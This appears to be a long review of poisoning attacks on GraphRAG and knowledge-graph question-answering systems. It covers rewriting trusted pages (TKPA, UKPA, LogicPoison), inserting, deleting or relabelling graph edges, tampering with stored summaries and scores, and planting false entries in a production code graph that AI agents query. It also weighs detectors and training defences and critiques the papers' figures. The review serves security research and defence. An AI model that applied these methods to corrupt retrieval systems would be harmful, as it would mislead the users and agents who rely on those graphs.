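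Suppose the target is Corvane Cells, and both measures of centrality run from 0 to 1. In a small community of battery firms, Corvane has links to four of the five other members ($D_e = 0.8$), lies on most of the paths between them ($C_e = 0.7$), and the summary is 200 words long. The score, using natural logarithms, is $1.8 \times 1.7 / \log 201$, or about 0.58. In the larger community of parts makers, Corvane has links to only five of 25 members ($D_e = 0.2$), $C_e$ is 0.1, and the summary is 800 words long. The score there is about 0.20, so the attacker chooses the battery firms. Centrality accounts for most of the gap, because the logarithm limits the effect of length: a summary four times as long lowers the score by only a fifth.

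The attacker then looks at the target, its immediate neighbours and the edges among them, and collects the chunks of text behind that small piece of graph. A further score ranks the chunks:

$$C_{\text{score}} = 0.5\, S_{\text{graph}} + 0.3\, S_{\text{semantic}} + 0.2\, S_{\text{attitude}}$$

$S_{\text{graph}}$ uses PageRank, which rates a node highly when other highly rated nodes link to it. $S_{\text{semantic}}$ is the similarity between the chunk and the question, and $S_{\text{attitude}}$ is a language model's rating of how emotive the chunk is. GPT-4o rewrites the highest-ranked chunks, altering facts or tone but keeping the style. The new text replaces the old, and the changes reach the community summaries when the graph is next built.

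| Document | TKPA, ASR (%) | PoisonedRAG, ASR (%) | Words changed, minimum | Words changed, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Little Prince* | 93.1 | 71.5 | 48 | 155 |
| Financial crisis of 2007–2008 | 89.5 | 68.9 | 76 | 325 |
| Japanese asset price bubble | 91.2 | 70.8 | 113 | 334 |

The average ASR was 91.3 per cent for TKPA and 70.4 per cent for PoisonedRAG. A crude attack that inserted emotive words such as "excellent" into the text had an ASR of 16.1 per cent. TKPA's ASR was 55.8 per cent when only the top chunk was rewritten, 81.3 per cent with two chunks and 91.2 per cent with three. Rewriting more chunks added little.

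These edits are small relative to the whole document, but they may change much of the passages they touch. Microsoft's default chunk size is 300 tokens, so three chunks hold roughly 675 words. If Wen and colleagues used that setting, the average of 325 words they changed would be nearly half the text in the three chunks.

The published totals also need correcting. Wen and colleagues report that *The Little Prince* has 94,496 words and that their lightest attack changed 48 of them, or about 0.05 per cent. The English translation has about 17,000 words, so 94,496 is probably a count of characters, and the true share is nearer 0.3 per cent. An edit of that size is still easy to overlook. The figures for the Wikipedia articles may contain the same error.

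### How far the success rate can be trusted

The three tests together contain only 60 to 90 questions. The gap of about 21 points over PoisonedRAG is large enough to take seriously, but the smaller differences are not. Wen and colleagues conclude that the chunk score works best when the graph has the most weight, yet their chosen weights beat equal weights by only about one question (91.2 per cent against 89.8). Their evidence that the three signals work better together is much stronger, because PageRank alone gave only 65.3 per cent.

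Using a language model as the judge adds some uncertainty. In one test, a language model scored 58 explanatory answers about building rules, and its verdicts agreed with a strict written rubric on 50. A similar error rate would affect three or four verdicts in a set of 25, though not necessarily all in the attacker's favour.

A more basic problem is that the attacker Wen and colleagues describe could not calculate the vulnerability score directly. They assume someone who can edit a few trusted pages but has no access to the finished graph. The score depends on degree, betweenness, PageRank and the length of a community summary, which are all measured from that graph. The attacker would first need a substitute for those measurements.

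If the article is public, the attacker can build a private copy of the graph and measure that instead, since the text is on the web and the software is free. The copy would not be exact. The owner may use a different language model or chunk size (Microsoft reports good results with 1,200 tokens as well as 300), and either could change which entities the software extracts and how it groups them. A company's graph may also include private files that give Corvane dozens of links the attacker doesn't know about.

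How much this matters depends on how precise the attacker has to be. The attacker uses the measurements to find three passages worth rewriting, and for a question about Corvane's owner, the passages that name both companies are obvious candidates. Ranking chunks only by their similarity to the question still gave an ASR of 58.2 per cent, which is a rough guide to how well the attack would work without the graph. That figure may be too high, since the graph could already have narrowed the list of chunks. A better experiment would choose the passages using one build of the graph and then attack another, made with different settings and extra documents. Wen and colleagues report no such test.

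An attacker might also try to recover the real graph by querying the system. *Query-Efficient Agentic Graph Extraction Attacks on GraphRAG Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks of this type. This approach would suit a graph built partly from private files, but the attacker needs access to the system as well as to the page.

### How UKPA splits an entity

UKPA exploits Microsoft GraphRAG's rule that mentions from separate chunks become one node only if their names and types match. Neo4j's *Entity resolution* describes a similar default in one of its graph-building tools, which merges nodes with the same label and name.

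Three sentences show what an attacker can do with this rule:

> Corvane Cells makes batteries for electric vans. It supplies Halden Motors. Orrin Holdings bought Corvane Cells in 2021.

Suppose the first chunk ends after the second sentence. The extracting model sees that "It" means Corvane Cells and records that Corvane supplies Halden. From the second chunk it records that Orrin owns Corvane. The names match, so the software merges them, and a path runs from Halden through Corvane to Orrin. Now the attacker makes two changes:

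> Corvane Cells makes batteries for electric vans. The group supplies Halden Motors. Orrin Holdings bought Corvane in 2021.

| Statement | Node before the edit | Possible node after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Makes batteries | Corvane Cells | Corvane Cells |
| Supplies Halden Motors | Corvane Cells | The group |
| Belongs to Orrin Holdings | Corvane Cells | Corvane |

One company has become three nodes, and no path leads from Halden to Orrin. Every sentence is still true, and a person would easily understand the passage. The split is not certain, because a capable model may work out that "the group" is Corvane Cells, which appears in the same chunk. The model has less context for identifying "Corvane" in the next chunk.

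Wen and colleagues attribute the attack's success to broken chains of reference, the pronouns and descriptions that tie mentions together across chunks. Microsoft describes its software as joining chunks only by names and types, which doesn't quite fit that explanation. Pronouns matter within a chunk, where the model has to decide what "it" refers to, so changing a name should do more lasting damage than changing a pronoun. An attacker could also exploit the type. A sentence such as "Halden's vans run on Corvane Cells" could lead the model to record Corvane Cells as a product instead of a company, and the two entries would remain separate despite having the same name.

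To choose its edits, UKPA has GPT-4o list the mentions in each chunk and write several alternatives that keep the grammar and local meaning. It then extracts a small graph from each alternative and scores the change:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{score}} = 0.25\, S_{\text{entity}} + 0.25\, S_{\text{relation}} + 0.5\,(1 - S_{\text{vec}})$$

$S_{\text{entity}}$ and $S_{\text{relation}}$ measure how far the extracted entities and relations differ from those in the original chunk, while $S_{\text{vec}}$ is the similarity of the two texts' embeddings. All this needs only the text and a language model, so UKPA, unlike TKPA, stays within the access it assumes the attacker has. Wen and colleagues present the last term as keeping the new text close in meaning to the old, but as printed it raises the score when the meaning moves further away. The other limits on the rewriting, such as the small number of edits,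 must then keep the meaning close.

### What UKPA did to the graph

Changing 60 words of the Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian War reduced accuracy from 95 to 50 per cent on Microsoft GraphRAG and from 90 to 45 per cent on LightRAG. The paper gives the article's length as 134,072 words, but this may again be a count of characters. An older method that swaps words for synonyms, without considering who or what they refer to, left both systems at 85 per cent.

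All of these accuracies are multiples of five, which suggests a set of 20 questions. If so, the main result is a fall from 19 correct answers to 10, which is too large to explain by chance in the choice of questions, even with so few. The ten-point effect of synonyms on Microsoft GraphRAG would be a difference of only two questions.

The graphs themselves changed even more than the answers:

| System and document | Nodes, before and after | Edges, before and after | Original nodes kept (%) | Original edges kept (%) |
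|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GraphRAG, war article | 347, 327 | 379, 390 | 56.5 | 27.7 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, *The Little Prince* | 104, 97 | 119, 121 | 57.7 | 35.3 |
| LightRAG, war article | 436, 405 | 388, 378 | 43.4 | 14.4 |
| LightRAG, *The Little Prince* | 163, 131 | 175, 167 | 39.3 | 23.4 |

In the first row, the number of edges barely changed, but only about 105 of the original 379 remained, and different edges replaced the rest.

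These figures fit poorly with Wen and colleagues' explanation. If the edits mainly split entities, the graph should gain nodes, as it did in the Corvane example, but the number of nodes fell in all four tests. It is also hard to see how changing 60 words could remove about 274 edges, more than four per word.

Part of the answer is probably that language models don't extract exactly the same graph each time, even from the same text. Two builds from the untouched article might differ in many edges, because a slightly different name for an entity creates a different node. Wen and colleagues don't report that comparison, so the loss of edges includes both the attack's effect and ordinary variation between builds. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of the attack's effect, because the synonym test also involved a rebuild but lowered accuracy far less.

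The tests may also overstate the danger to a larger system. Each graph was built from a single document, so if that document stopped linking Corvane to Orrin, no other source could supply the link. In a collection where ten other pages use the full name "Corvane Cells", the path would survive an edit to one of them. An attacker would have more success targeting an obscure fact that appears on only one page.

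Better name matching could repair some splits. *Less is More* (2025) presents DEG-RAG, which merges different records of the same entity, then filters out relations that look wrong. It removed 40 per cent of the entities and relations in graphs built by language models, which suggests that such graphs can contain a lot of duplication and error even without an attacker. This method might well join "Corvane" to "Corvane Cells", but it would have more trouble with "The group", which could refer to any company. Looser matching may also merge two firms that merely have similar names, and an attacker could choose a name to cause this.

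### Detectors that look at the text

Wen and colleagues tried to detect both attacks with a perplexity filter and with a language model that classified each chunk as clean or poisoned. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged chunks that were poisoned) with recall (the share of poisoned chunks that were flagged) and equal 1 for a perfect detector. The perplexity filter scored 0.07 on TKPA and 0.04 on UKPA, and the language model scored 0.13 and 0.11. At its best, the language model found 12 per cent of the poisoned chunks, and about six in seven of the chunks it flagged were clean.

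A further check on UKPA compared the meaning of each modified chunk with the original and scored 0.07. A low score is expected because the attack barely changes the meaning. But a defender who has the original could find every edit with an ordinary word-by-word comparison. The difficulty is deciding which of a page's many changes are harmful, and an owner who accepts each new version automatically never makes that decision.

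### Whether a revert would come in time

On a public wiki, other editors may undo the change before the system copies the page. How often they would depends on the kind of edit. In *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, the philosopher P.D. Magnus lists 36 invented claims that he added to articles on philosophers in late 2007. Editors reverted 15, flagged three more as doubtful and left 18 unfixed. One of the unfixed claims was that Bertrand Russell had published poetry under a pseudonym. Magnus (2023) repeated the study in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and found "surprisingly similar results".

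Many of the reverts in the 2007 list were not independent. In three cases, an editor who removed one false claim then removed two others. Editors who find a bad contribution often check the same person's other edits, which helps against someone who edits many articles. This check offers less protection against one careful change to one page, and three rewritten passages in a single article could be enough for TKPA.

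Errors that attract no attention can last much longer, even on pages with many readers. *When Collaborative Maintenance Falls Short* (2025) examined Wikipedia's citations of retracted scientific papers. For citations added before the retraction, the median time to a correction was 3.68 years, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*. These citations were not vandalism and looked sound when editors added them, so the figure can't be used to predict how long a malicious edit would survive.

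A malicious Wikipedia edit may end up in a system's data even if editors quickly revert it. A system that loads Wikipedia from its periodic snapshots keeps whatever each article contained when it was copied, so an attacker who can predict that moment needs the edit to last only briefly. Course slides from Northeastern University suggest taking the snapshots at random times and including only text that has gone some time without a revert. The owner of a GraphRAG system could apply the same waiting period to their own crawler, but the graph would then always be a little out of date.

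Waiting works only if somebody objects to the edit in the meantime. Editors have reason to object to TKPA edits because they change facts or tone, and the longer rewrites would be conspicuous on a busy article about a financial crisis. Editors have almost no reason to object to UKPA edits, and may think that shortening "Corvane Cells" to "Corvane" is an improvement.

Once the page is in the graph, reverting it on the wiki doesn't change the graph until the graph's owner fetches the page again and rebuilds everything derived from it, including the edge, the merged descriptions and the community summaries.

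### LogicPoison: clear names in the wrong places

*LogicPoison*, a paper at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, takes a different approach from UKPA. Its attack leaves every name intact and swaps entities with others of the same type, such as one company for another. Suppose a trusted article on the battery industry contains two sentences:

> Corvane Cells has belonged to Orrin Holdings since 2021. Velden Power has belonged to Brask Capital since 2019.

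The attacker swaps the two owners, leaving the article with the same companies, number of relations and style. The owners need to be the same type of entity because a reader would notice a sentence in which a battery firm belonged to a city, and software that matches on name and type would create a new node for a familiar name if its type had changed.

Unlike UKPA, which exploits failed merging, a swap depends on merging being done correctly. The edited sentence uses the exact name "Brask Capital", so the new ownership edge attaches to the genuine Brask node, which is already linked to the company's head office and chief executive. The false owner therefore already has the neighbours that an attacker using GRAGPoison has to plant.

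The choice of entity determines how far the damage spreads. Swapping the names of two large carmakers throughout an article would disturb every question whose answer depends on either of them. Replacing Corvane with another firm in one sentence about Halden's suppliers would affect few questions besides those about Halden, but it would lead the multi-hop question about the owner to the wrong firm at its first step. If the graph records no owner for that firm, the search stops there.

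The step-by-step check that Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues designed could detect that dead end, but not the swapped owners. Corvane has exactly one owner in the graph and Brask has exactly one head office, so every step returns a single answer. The repair would also have no true edge to restore unless another document had supplied it.

Another document might contradict the swap, so the owner could try to find it by comparing facts across the whole collection. Research on Wikipedia suggests that this would be slow. The Signpost (2025), the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors, reported on a study that used an AI tool called CLAIRE and found that at least 3.3 per cent of facts in the English edition contradict another fact there. Outdated information and simple mistakes can cause these contradictions. At the same rate, a reviewer of a 10,000-fact collection would have at least 330 contradictory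 facts to examine, even if no attacker had changed anything.

Automatic detectors can't yet clear that backlog on their own. The best one in the study had an AUROC of 75.1 per cent, meaning that, given one contradictory fact and one consistent fact, it would rate the contradictory one as more suspect about three times in four. The lead author considered language models useful assistants for the job but not ready to do it unaided. And if the article on the battery industry is the only page that names Corvane's owner, the swap creates no inconsistency for a detector to find.

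## Edges added, deleted or relabelled in a question-answering graph

An attacker can bypass extraction by adding, deleting or relabelling edges directly in the graph. In the running example, the attacker wants to stop the system from correctly answering who owns Halden's supplier.

| Edit | Example | What the system then finds |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Add (Brask Capital, owns, Corvane Cells) | Two owners, one of them false |
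| Deletion | Remove (Orrin Holdings, owns, Corvane Cells) | No owner |
| Relabelling | Change Orrin's edge from "owns" to "advises" | No owner, and a false statement about Orrin |

Relabelling an edge removes a true fact and adds a false one in a single edit. The same nodes remain joined by the same number of edges, so a monitor that checks only the graph's shape would miss the change. Most of the research concerns insertion.

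Attacks of this kind are older than KG-RAG. By 2019, researchers were adding false triples to mislead graph embeddings, the lists of numbers that software learns for entities and relations to predict missing links. *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) then examined systems that reason over a graph.

### Completing a false path

Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who can read the graph and add triples to it. The attacker knows nothing about the retriever, the language model or the prompts, doesn't know the correct answers, and never sees the system's replies. Every added triple must use entities and relations already in the graph, because an unfamiliar name would be easier to notice.

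One example is a question about the country where the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot. The true path runs from the film to the town of Manchester in Massachusetts, and from there to the United States. Adding a false edge from that town to England creates a second path, which ends at the United Kingdom, and the system gives that as its answer.

The attack builds such paths automatically:

1. GPT-4 suggests wrong answers that sound plausible, and the software matches them to entities in the graph until it has five. For the film question these should be countries, since the answering model would probably ignore a person or an event even if the retriever supplied one.
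2. A second language model, trained on the graph, suggests relation paths. These are sequences of relations without the entities between them, such as "filmed in" followed by "in country". The model learned from the shortest paths between the subjects of questions and their correct answers, so it tends to suggest routes that a KG-RAG system would also take.
3. The software starts at the subject of the question and follows genuine edges for every relation in the path except the last. It then uses the last relation to attach the wrong answer.

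If the path has relations $r_1$ to $r_l$, the subject of the question is $e_q$ and the wrong answer is $\hat{a}$, the result is

$$e_q \xrightarrow{\;r_1\;} e_1 \xrightarrow{\;r_2\;} \cdots \xrightarrow{\;r_{l-1}\;} e_{l-1} \xrightarrow{\;r_l\;} \hat{a},$$

where only the final edge is false. In the film example, that would be an edge from Manchester straight to the United Kingdom. The published illustration puts the false edge one step earlier and lets a genuine edge finish the path, but the effect is the same. Sometimes the graph has no genuine edges that fit the start of the path, or too few. The software then picks a random entity as a bridge and inserts the whole path, which makes for stranger statements.

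The attacker adds up to four triples for each wrong answer, with a limit of 20 per question. The tests used two standard sets of questions about Freebase, WebQSP and CWQ. WebQSP has 1,628 questions, about two-thirds of which need only one relation. CWQ has 3,531, about three in five of which need two or more. Each question has its own Freebase extract of about 4,200 triples on average, so adding 20 triples enlarges it by roughly 0.5 per cent.

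That percentage applies to one question at a time. Attacking all of WebQSP in a single shared graph could take up to 32,560 insertions, and the false edges for one question might interfere with those for another. The separate extracts prevent this interference, so the experiment is closer to an attack on a few particular questions.

### What 20 triples did to four systems

Zhao and colleagues attacked four KG-RAG systems and compared the results with those of a cruder attack. Both attacks added 20 triples per question. The cruder one copied triples about the subject of the question and replaced the entity at the other end with a random one. In the table, F1 combines precision and recall for the system's list of answers, while exact match requires the whole list to be right. All figures are percentages.

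| System and questions | F1, no attack | F1, random edits | F1, attack | Exact match, no attack | Exact match, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG, WebQSP | 70.3 | 67.4 | 38.1 | 45.8 | 8.9 |
| RoG, CWQ | 54.9 | 49.8 | 36.5 | 47.2 | 26.7 |
| SubgraphRAG, WebQSP | 66.9 | 66.1 | 50.2 | 51.3 | 27.5 |
| SubgraphRAG, CWQ | 49.7 | 47.4 | 41.8 | 41.6 | 32.9 |
| GCR, WebQSP | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.9 | 44.3 | 34.5 |
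| GCR, CWQ | 52.3 | 50.0 | 46.9 | 36.8 | 31.4 |
| G-retriever, WebQSP | 52.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 | 31.9 | 25.9 |

The paper's discussion says exact match for SubgraphRAG fell by 65 and 34 per cent, but these scores imply falls of 46 and 21 per cent. The scores are safer to rely on. G-retriever has no result on CWQ because processing the data would have taken more than 100 hours.

Random edits lowered RoG's F1 on WebQSP by only three points, while the same number of chosen edits lowered it by 32. The attack's effect therefore depends much more on where the false edges go than on how many there are. Raising the limit above four triples per wrong answer made little difference.

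RoG's exact match fell from 45.8 to 8.9 per cent, but a single false item makes an otherwise correct list fail this measure. RoG still gave at least one correct answer to 76 per cent of the WebQSP questions, compared with 86 per cent before the attack. The share of its answers that were correct fell much further, from 74 to 34 per cent. Most of the damage came from false answers appearing beside true ones, as one would expect from an attacker who can only add to the graph. The first answer was one of the attacker's on 43 per cent of the questions, so a user who reads only that answer may still often be misled.

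### Why GCR lost so much less

RoG and GCR both retrieve paths, but RoG lost 46 per cent of its original F1 score on WebQSP, while GCR lost only 10 per cent. RoG uses a language model trained on the graph to plan relation paths, collects the chains of triples that fit them, and uses the same model to write the answer. GCR uses a specialised model to generate a few specific chains, each with a candidate answer, and a general-purpose model (GPT-3.5 Turbo in these tests) to make the final choice. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the second model protects GCR because it can reject a candidate that conflicts with knowledge from its training.

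In another experiment, they kept RoG's retrieval and replaced the model that writes the answer. F1 still fell by 36 per cent with GPT-3.5 Turbo and by 39 per cent with GPT-4. Using a general-purpose model to write the answer therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap.

The rest probably comes from how the two systems choose their evidence. RoG is likely to collect a false edge that fits its planned path along with the true ones, whereas GCR keeps only a few candidates, so the false edge may not be among them. The attack also had a particular advantage against RoG because it used RoG's own model to suggest relation paths, which put the false edges on paths RoG was likely to search. The experiment's rules allow this, since the model is public and the attacker never touches the running system. An attacker who had to guess the paths with another model might do less well.

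G-retriever's smaller loss may have a different cause. It gives the language model the retrieved triples mainly as a soft prompt, a set of numbers placed ahead of the question, rather than as text. Zhao and colleagues think this makes a false statement harder for an attacker to control. In *BadSKP*, Lyu, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for backdoor attacks, in which a hidden trigger sets off the wrong behaviour. Attacks designed for text readily compromised systems that write the graph out as text, but were less successful where a soft prompt was also present. BadSKP is itself an attack on systems with soft prompts, so the encoding is not a dependable defence. G-retriever also had the lowest scores to begin with, so its scores had less room to fall.

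### False edges that go unused

The retriever picked up at least one false triple for more than 90 per cent of the attacked questions. But on CWQ, SubgraphRAG repeated a false answer in only about half of the cases where it had retrieved one.

For example, one question asked which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet, the former president of Chile, to a government position. Before the attack, RoG followed her nationality to Chile and answered Spanish, one of five answers that the test accepts. After the attack, it retrieved seven chains, six of them false. One false chain gave her German nationality, and the other five listed Italian, Portuguese, French, German and Dutch as languages of Chile. RoG then answered Italian, German, French and Spanish.

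Zhao and colleagues attribute such omissions to the language model's own knowledge, which can lead it to reject a claim it has been given. The example only partly fits this explanation. A model that knew which languages Chileans speak would have as much reason to reject Italian as Dutch, and Portuguese was reached through the same relation ("official language") as French. The model is clearly selective, but neither an attacker nor a defender could easily predict which claims it will reject.

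When a reply contained any false answers, they usually made up a large part of the list. An attack therefore tended either to fail on a question or to badly corrupt the reply, and an average score does not show this.

Stronger models gave limited protection. With RoG's retrieval, exact match on WebQSP fell from 41.3 to 8.9 per cent for GPT-4, and from 41.9 to 11.8 per cent for a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. Both models are now old. A newer one may have learned enough in training to reject more false claims about films and presidents, but its training data would not include who supplies a private company with battery cells.

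*Making Theft Useless* (2026), a paper on protecting graphs from thieves, gives some idea of how hard it is for a defender to find false triples before anyone asks a question. In its scheme, the owner of a valuable graph adds plausible false triples so that a stolen copy gives wrong answers, and authorised users hold a key that filters them out. About 80 per cent of the false triples survived attempts to clean the graph. The owner can remove them only because the owner labelled them in advance, and a victim of tampering has no such labels.

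### Cutting the links between documents

Deletion has received less attention. *GraphRAG-LTM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested attackers with three levels of access, and only those at the third level could delete triples. At the first level, the attacker sees how the system ranks the passages it retrieves, and replaces a few words of the question with synonyms until the useful passages drop down the ranking. At the second, the attacker also has the retriever's gradients, which indicate how changing a given word would shift the ranking. At the third, the attacker can also delete triples from the small graph that the software assembles for each question. An attacker with this access might be an insider, or someone who has broken into the component that processes the graph.

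A user who rewords their own question harms nobody else, so the first two levels matter mainly if the attacker can alter other people's questions before they reach the system.

The main experiments used KG2RAG, which extracts triples from documents and links each triple to the passage it came from. The software finds the ten passages closest to the question, follows their triples to further passages, and gives the language model the best ten. The attack deletes 5 per cent of the triples in the question's graph, starting with bridging triples, which join the central entities of two documents. If one document is about Halden Motors and another is about Corvane Cells, the "supplies" edge between them is a bridging triple, and without it the software can't get from the first document to the second. If a graph has too few bridging triples, the attack deletes other triples to reach 5 per cent.

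The effect on retrieval depended heavily on whether the attacker had also changed the question. The table shows the system's F1 score, in per cent, for finding the sentences that support the answer to HotpotQA questions with one of the retrievers.

| Question | Graph intact | Bridging triples deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 38.3 | 37.0 |
| Reworded using the rankings | 37.9 | 31.3 |
| Reworded using the gradients | 33.5 | 31.8 |

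Rewording passages or deleting triples alone had little effect at the first level of access, but doing both lowered the score by seven points. Tang and colleagues think the graph normally provides a second route to the evidence. If rewording pushes a passage out of the top ten, a triple in another passage can still lead back to it, unless the attacker has deleted that triple.

The rewording harmed the answers much more than the deletions did. On the same questions, deletion alone reduced F1 from 55.8 to 52.8 per cent, the gradient-based rewording reduced it to 28.6, and both together reduced it to 27.4. As with insertion, the choice of edges mattered more than the number. Deleting the same number of triples at random left the average F1 almost unchanged, at 30.8 per cent before and after, across nine combinations of retriever and question set.

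These losses are modest, but they may be larger in other systems. KG2RAG uses triples to help select passages, and the attack leaves the passages intact, so the language model may still read that Orrin owns Corvane. A system that reads only triples loses that fact altogether.

Research on incomplete graphs gives a better idea of what deletion would do there, although these studies don't involve attacks. *MissDiag* (2026) compared several types of question-answering system and found that removing evidence next to the answer caused the most consistent losses. Removing context near the starting point sometimes made no difference and sometimes helped, perhaps because it left fewer irrelevant facts to sort through. An attacker who could delete one edge would therefore do better to remove Orrin's ownership of Corvane than an unrelated fact about Halden.

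Losing edges at the starting point can reduce accuracy, however. *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026) describes a test on CWQ that removed growing shares of the edges attached to the main entity in each question. Every system lost accuracy. ToG and KBQA-o1 lost the most because they move through the graph one edge at a time and cannot follow a route if its first edge is missing.

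Deletion is also hard to recognise as an attack, because a company with no recorded owner looks like one of the many gaps in any large graph. An added edge that gives a company a second owner creates a contradiction that a reviewer can look into.

### Altered summaries and scores

Besides nodes and edges, Microsoft GraphRAG stores a hierarchy of community summaries, and HippoRAG 2 stores scores calculated in advance with a version of PageRank. *Hop-Decayed Influence* is an attack on these additional structures. The attacker can write to the finished index but cannot access the source documents or make the software rebuild the graph. The attacker also needs a representative set of the questions users will ask, and could plausibly get one for a company whose staff run similar queries every week.

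The attack first looks for the nodes that matter to the most questions. Every question has one or more seed entities, the nodes that it names. A node's influence is

$$\text{Influence}(v) = \sum_{q \in Q} \; \sum_{s \in \text{Seeds}(q)} \lambda^{d(s,v)},$$

where $d(s,v)$ is the number of edges on the shortest path from seed $s$ to node $v$. The experiments used $\lambda = 0.5$, so a node's share of influence halves with each step, and ignored nodes more than four steps away.

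Suppose users ask three questions, one each naming Halden, Corvane and Orrin, and the three companies form a chain with Corvane in the middle. Corvane scores 1 for its own question and 0.5 for each of the others, a total of 2. Halden and Orrin each score 1 for their own question, 0.5 for Corvane's and 0.25 for the other's, a total of 1.75, so the attacker would start with Corvane.

Once the attacker has the targets, the attack can take one of these forms:

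- **Summaries:** the attacker adds false associations to the text that describes a target.
- **Edges:** the attacker joins a target to nodes that have little to do with it, so that retrieval wanders off in the wrong direction.
- **Scores:** the attacker cuts the highest scores to an average level and gives nodes from the middle of the ranking the top score. No fact in the graph changes, but the system retrieves the wrong ones.

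An attack counted as successful if the system gave any wrong answer to a question it had previously answered correctly. The most effective form of attack depended on the system. On Microsoft GraphRAG with the HotpotQA questions, false edges had an attack success rate (ASR) of 91.7 per cent, compared with 48.5 per cent for altered summaries. The highest rate overall came from altered scores on HippoRAG 2.

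These results are only a modest advance on document forgery. In the same experiments, GRAGPoison, which needs only forged documents, had success rates of 86 to 89 per cent. The new attack's success rate was two to seven points higher in three of the four combinations of system and question set, and half a point lower in the other. The new attack also needs permission to write to the index. Its main advantage is that it makes few changes.

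The attack's success in evading perplexity filters and paraphrasing is also unsurprising, because both defences deal with text, and a false edge or a changed score contains no unusual text to find. *Hop-Decayed Influence* acknowledges this mismatch and proposes better-suited defences, such as comparing a summary with the nodes beneath it at retrieval, or calculating scores in a way that a few extreme values can't distort. Both would reduce the speed that the stored structures are meant to provide.

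The paper also argues that tampering with a summary is hard to verify because a summary of many sources has no single correct version, but a defender can detect that a stored summary has changed without knowing the correct version. Microsoft GraphRAG keeps its summaries in ordinary files without a separate integrity check, so the owner could record a digital fingerprint of each file after indexing and compare it before use. This would detect all three forms of the attack unless the attacker could also rewrite the fingerprints. These checks would be harder to manage for a graph that changes all day, such as a database that AI agents both read and update.

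### Training a model on damaged graphs

A fingerprint doesn't help if the false edge was there from the start. In *DMI-RAG*, a poster for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Fei, Fei and colleagues propose a single method to make the language model less sensitive to inserted, deleted and relabelled edges.

The training has two parts. The first, meant to help with relabelled edges, where the meaning of a relation has changed, shows the model pairs of answers, one based on a clean graph and the other on a corrupted copy, and the model learns to favour the first. The second, meant to help with missing and added edges, trains the model to treat a graph as similar to a harmlessly altered copy and different from a corrupted one. One other model produces the harmless copies and another produces the corrupted ones, which become more convincing as the main model improves.

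Fei and colleagues tested this on Wikidata5M, a large extract from Wikidata, and altered up to 30 per cent of its edges, in equal parts insertion, deletion and relabelling. They measured the share of exact-match accuracy that each system lost:

$$\text{RDR} = 1 - \frac{\text{EM}_{\text{noisy}}}{\text{EM}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

On HotpotQA with 30 per cent of the edges altered, DMI-RAG's accuracy fell from 46.2 to 39.8 per cent, a relative loss of 13.9 per cent. The best competing method, a training method called ATM, fell from 43.1 to 30.2 per cent, a relative loss of 29.9 per cent, and a model with ordinary fine-tuning lost 49 per cent of its accuracy. With 10 per cent of the edges altered, the relative losses were 4.2 per cent for DMI-RAG and 12.3 per cent for ATM.

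Removing the first part of the training lowered accuracy by 4.0 points, and removing the second lowered it by 2.2. Fei and colleagues link the first loss to relabelling and the second to changes in the graph's structure. Relabelling may therefore be harder to withstand than structural changes, but the poster doesn't give separate accuracy figures for the three types of edit, so they can't be ranked reliably.

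Training takes a lot of computation. A model of seven billion parameters needs three or four rounds of about 13 hours each on 16 A100 graphics processors, or roughly 620 to 830 processor-hours. Answers also take 38 per cent longer. An owner who rents a language model through a commercial service may not be able to retrain it this way.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to a careful attacker. Thirty per cent of a 4,200-triple extract would be 1,260 edits, against the 20 that Zhao and colleagues allowed, but Fei and colleagues describe their main experiments as adding noise at a fixed rate, which suggests that most of the edits fell at random. If so, about 10 per cent of the original edges were deleted and another 10 per cent were relabelled. A two-step path would then survive with a probability of $0.8 \times 0.8$, or 64 per cent, and many of the false edges would be far from it.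 An attacker who chooses which edges to change can break that path every time with one deletion, or add a convincing alternative to it with one insertion.

The poster considers attackers who adapt to the defence. It reports that their changes were at least as easy to detect as random ones, because edits that misled one part of the model were easy for the other to detect. However, it gives no accuracy figures for these attacks, so it is unclear how many wrong answers they would have caused. A more direct test would be to run DMI-RAG against the 20 chosen triples per question that reduced RoG's exact match to 8.9 per cent.

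## A production code graph altered under AI agents: Oracle Poisoning

The edge-tampering experiments described so far used copies or extracts of graphs. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) tampered with a graph that an organisation was using. As part of an authorised security assessment, they added false entries to a Neo4j database of about 42 million nodes, asked AI agents questions whose answers depended on those entries, and then deleted the entries.

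The graph describes the source code of a large collection of software. Its nodes include functions (named pieces of a program that each do one job) and packages (bundles of code that other programs reuse). Its edges show which function calls which, and which project depends on which package. An AI agent, a language model that can use tools on its own, queries the graph when a developer asks whether some code is safe or which package to install.

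The agent queries the graph through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools and databases. When the agent calls a tool, an MCP server passes the query to Neo4j and returns the matching entries. No software ranks the entries by meaning or number of connections, so a false entry only has to match the query and doesn't need the supporting relations that GRAGPoison plants.

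The paper defines the attack formally. Let $G = (V, E, P)$ be the graph with its nodes, edges and properties, $T$ the tool that queries it, and $A$ the agent that draws a conclusion from the result. The attacker adds some nodes, $V_p$, and some edges, $E_p$, and may also change stored properties, which turns $P$ into $P'$. The altered graph is

$$G' = (V \cup V_p,\; E \cup E_p,\; P').$$

The attack succeeds if $A(T(G')) \neq A(T(G))$ and the agent's reasoning from the altered graph is still consistent. An oracle here is a source that the agent trusts without checking. The formula has no term for deleted nodes or edges, although the attacker in the paper could delete them too.

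### Why an agent's connection could write to the graph

Users had to sign in, but the MCP tools all connected to the database through a shared session with write permission. Neo4j could not distinguish between users, so it could not give them different rights. Anyone who had signed in could therefore add, change or delete entries.

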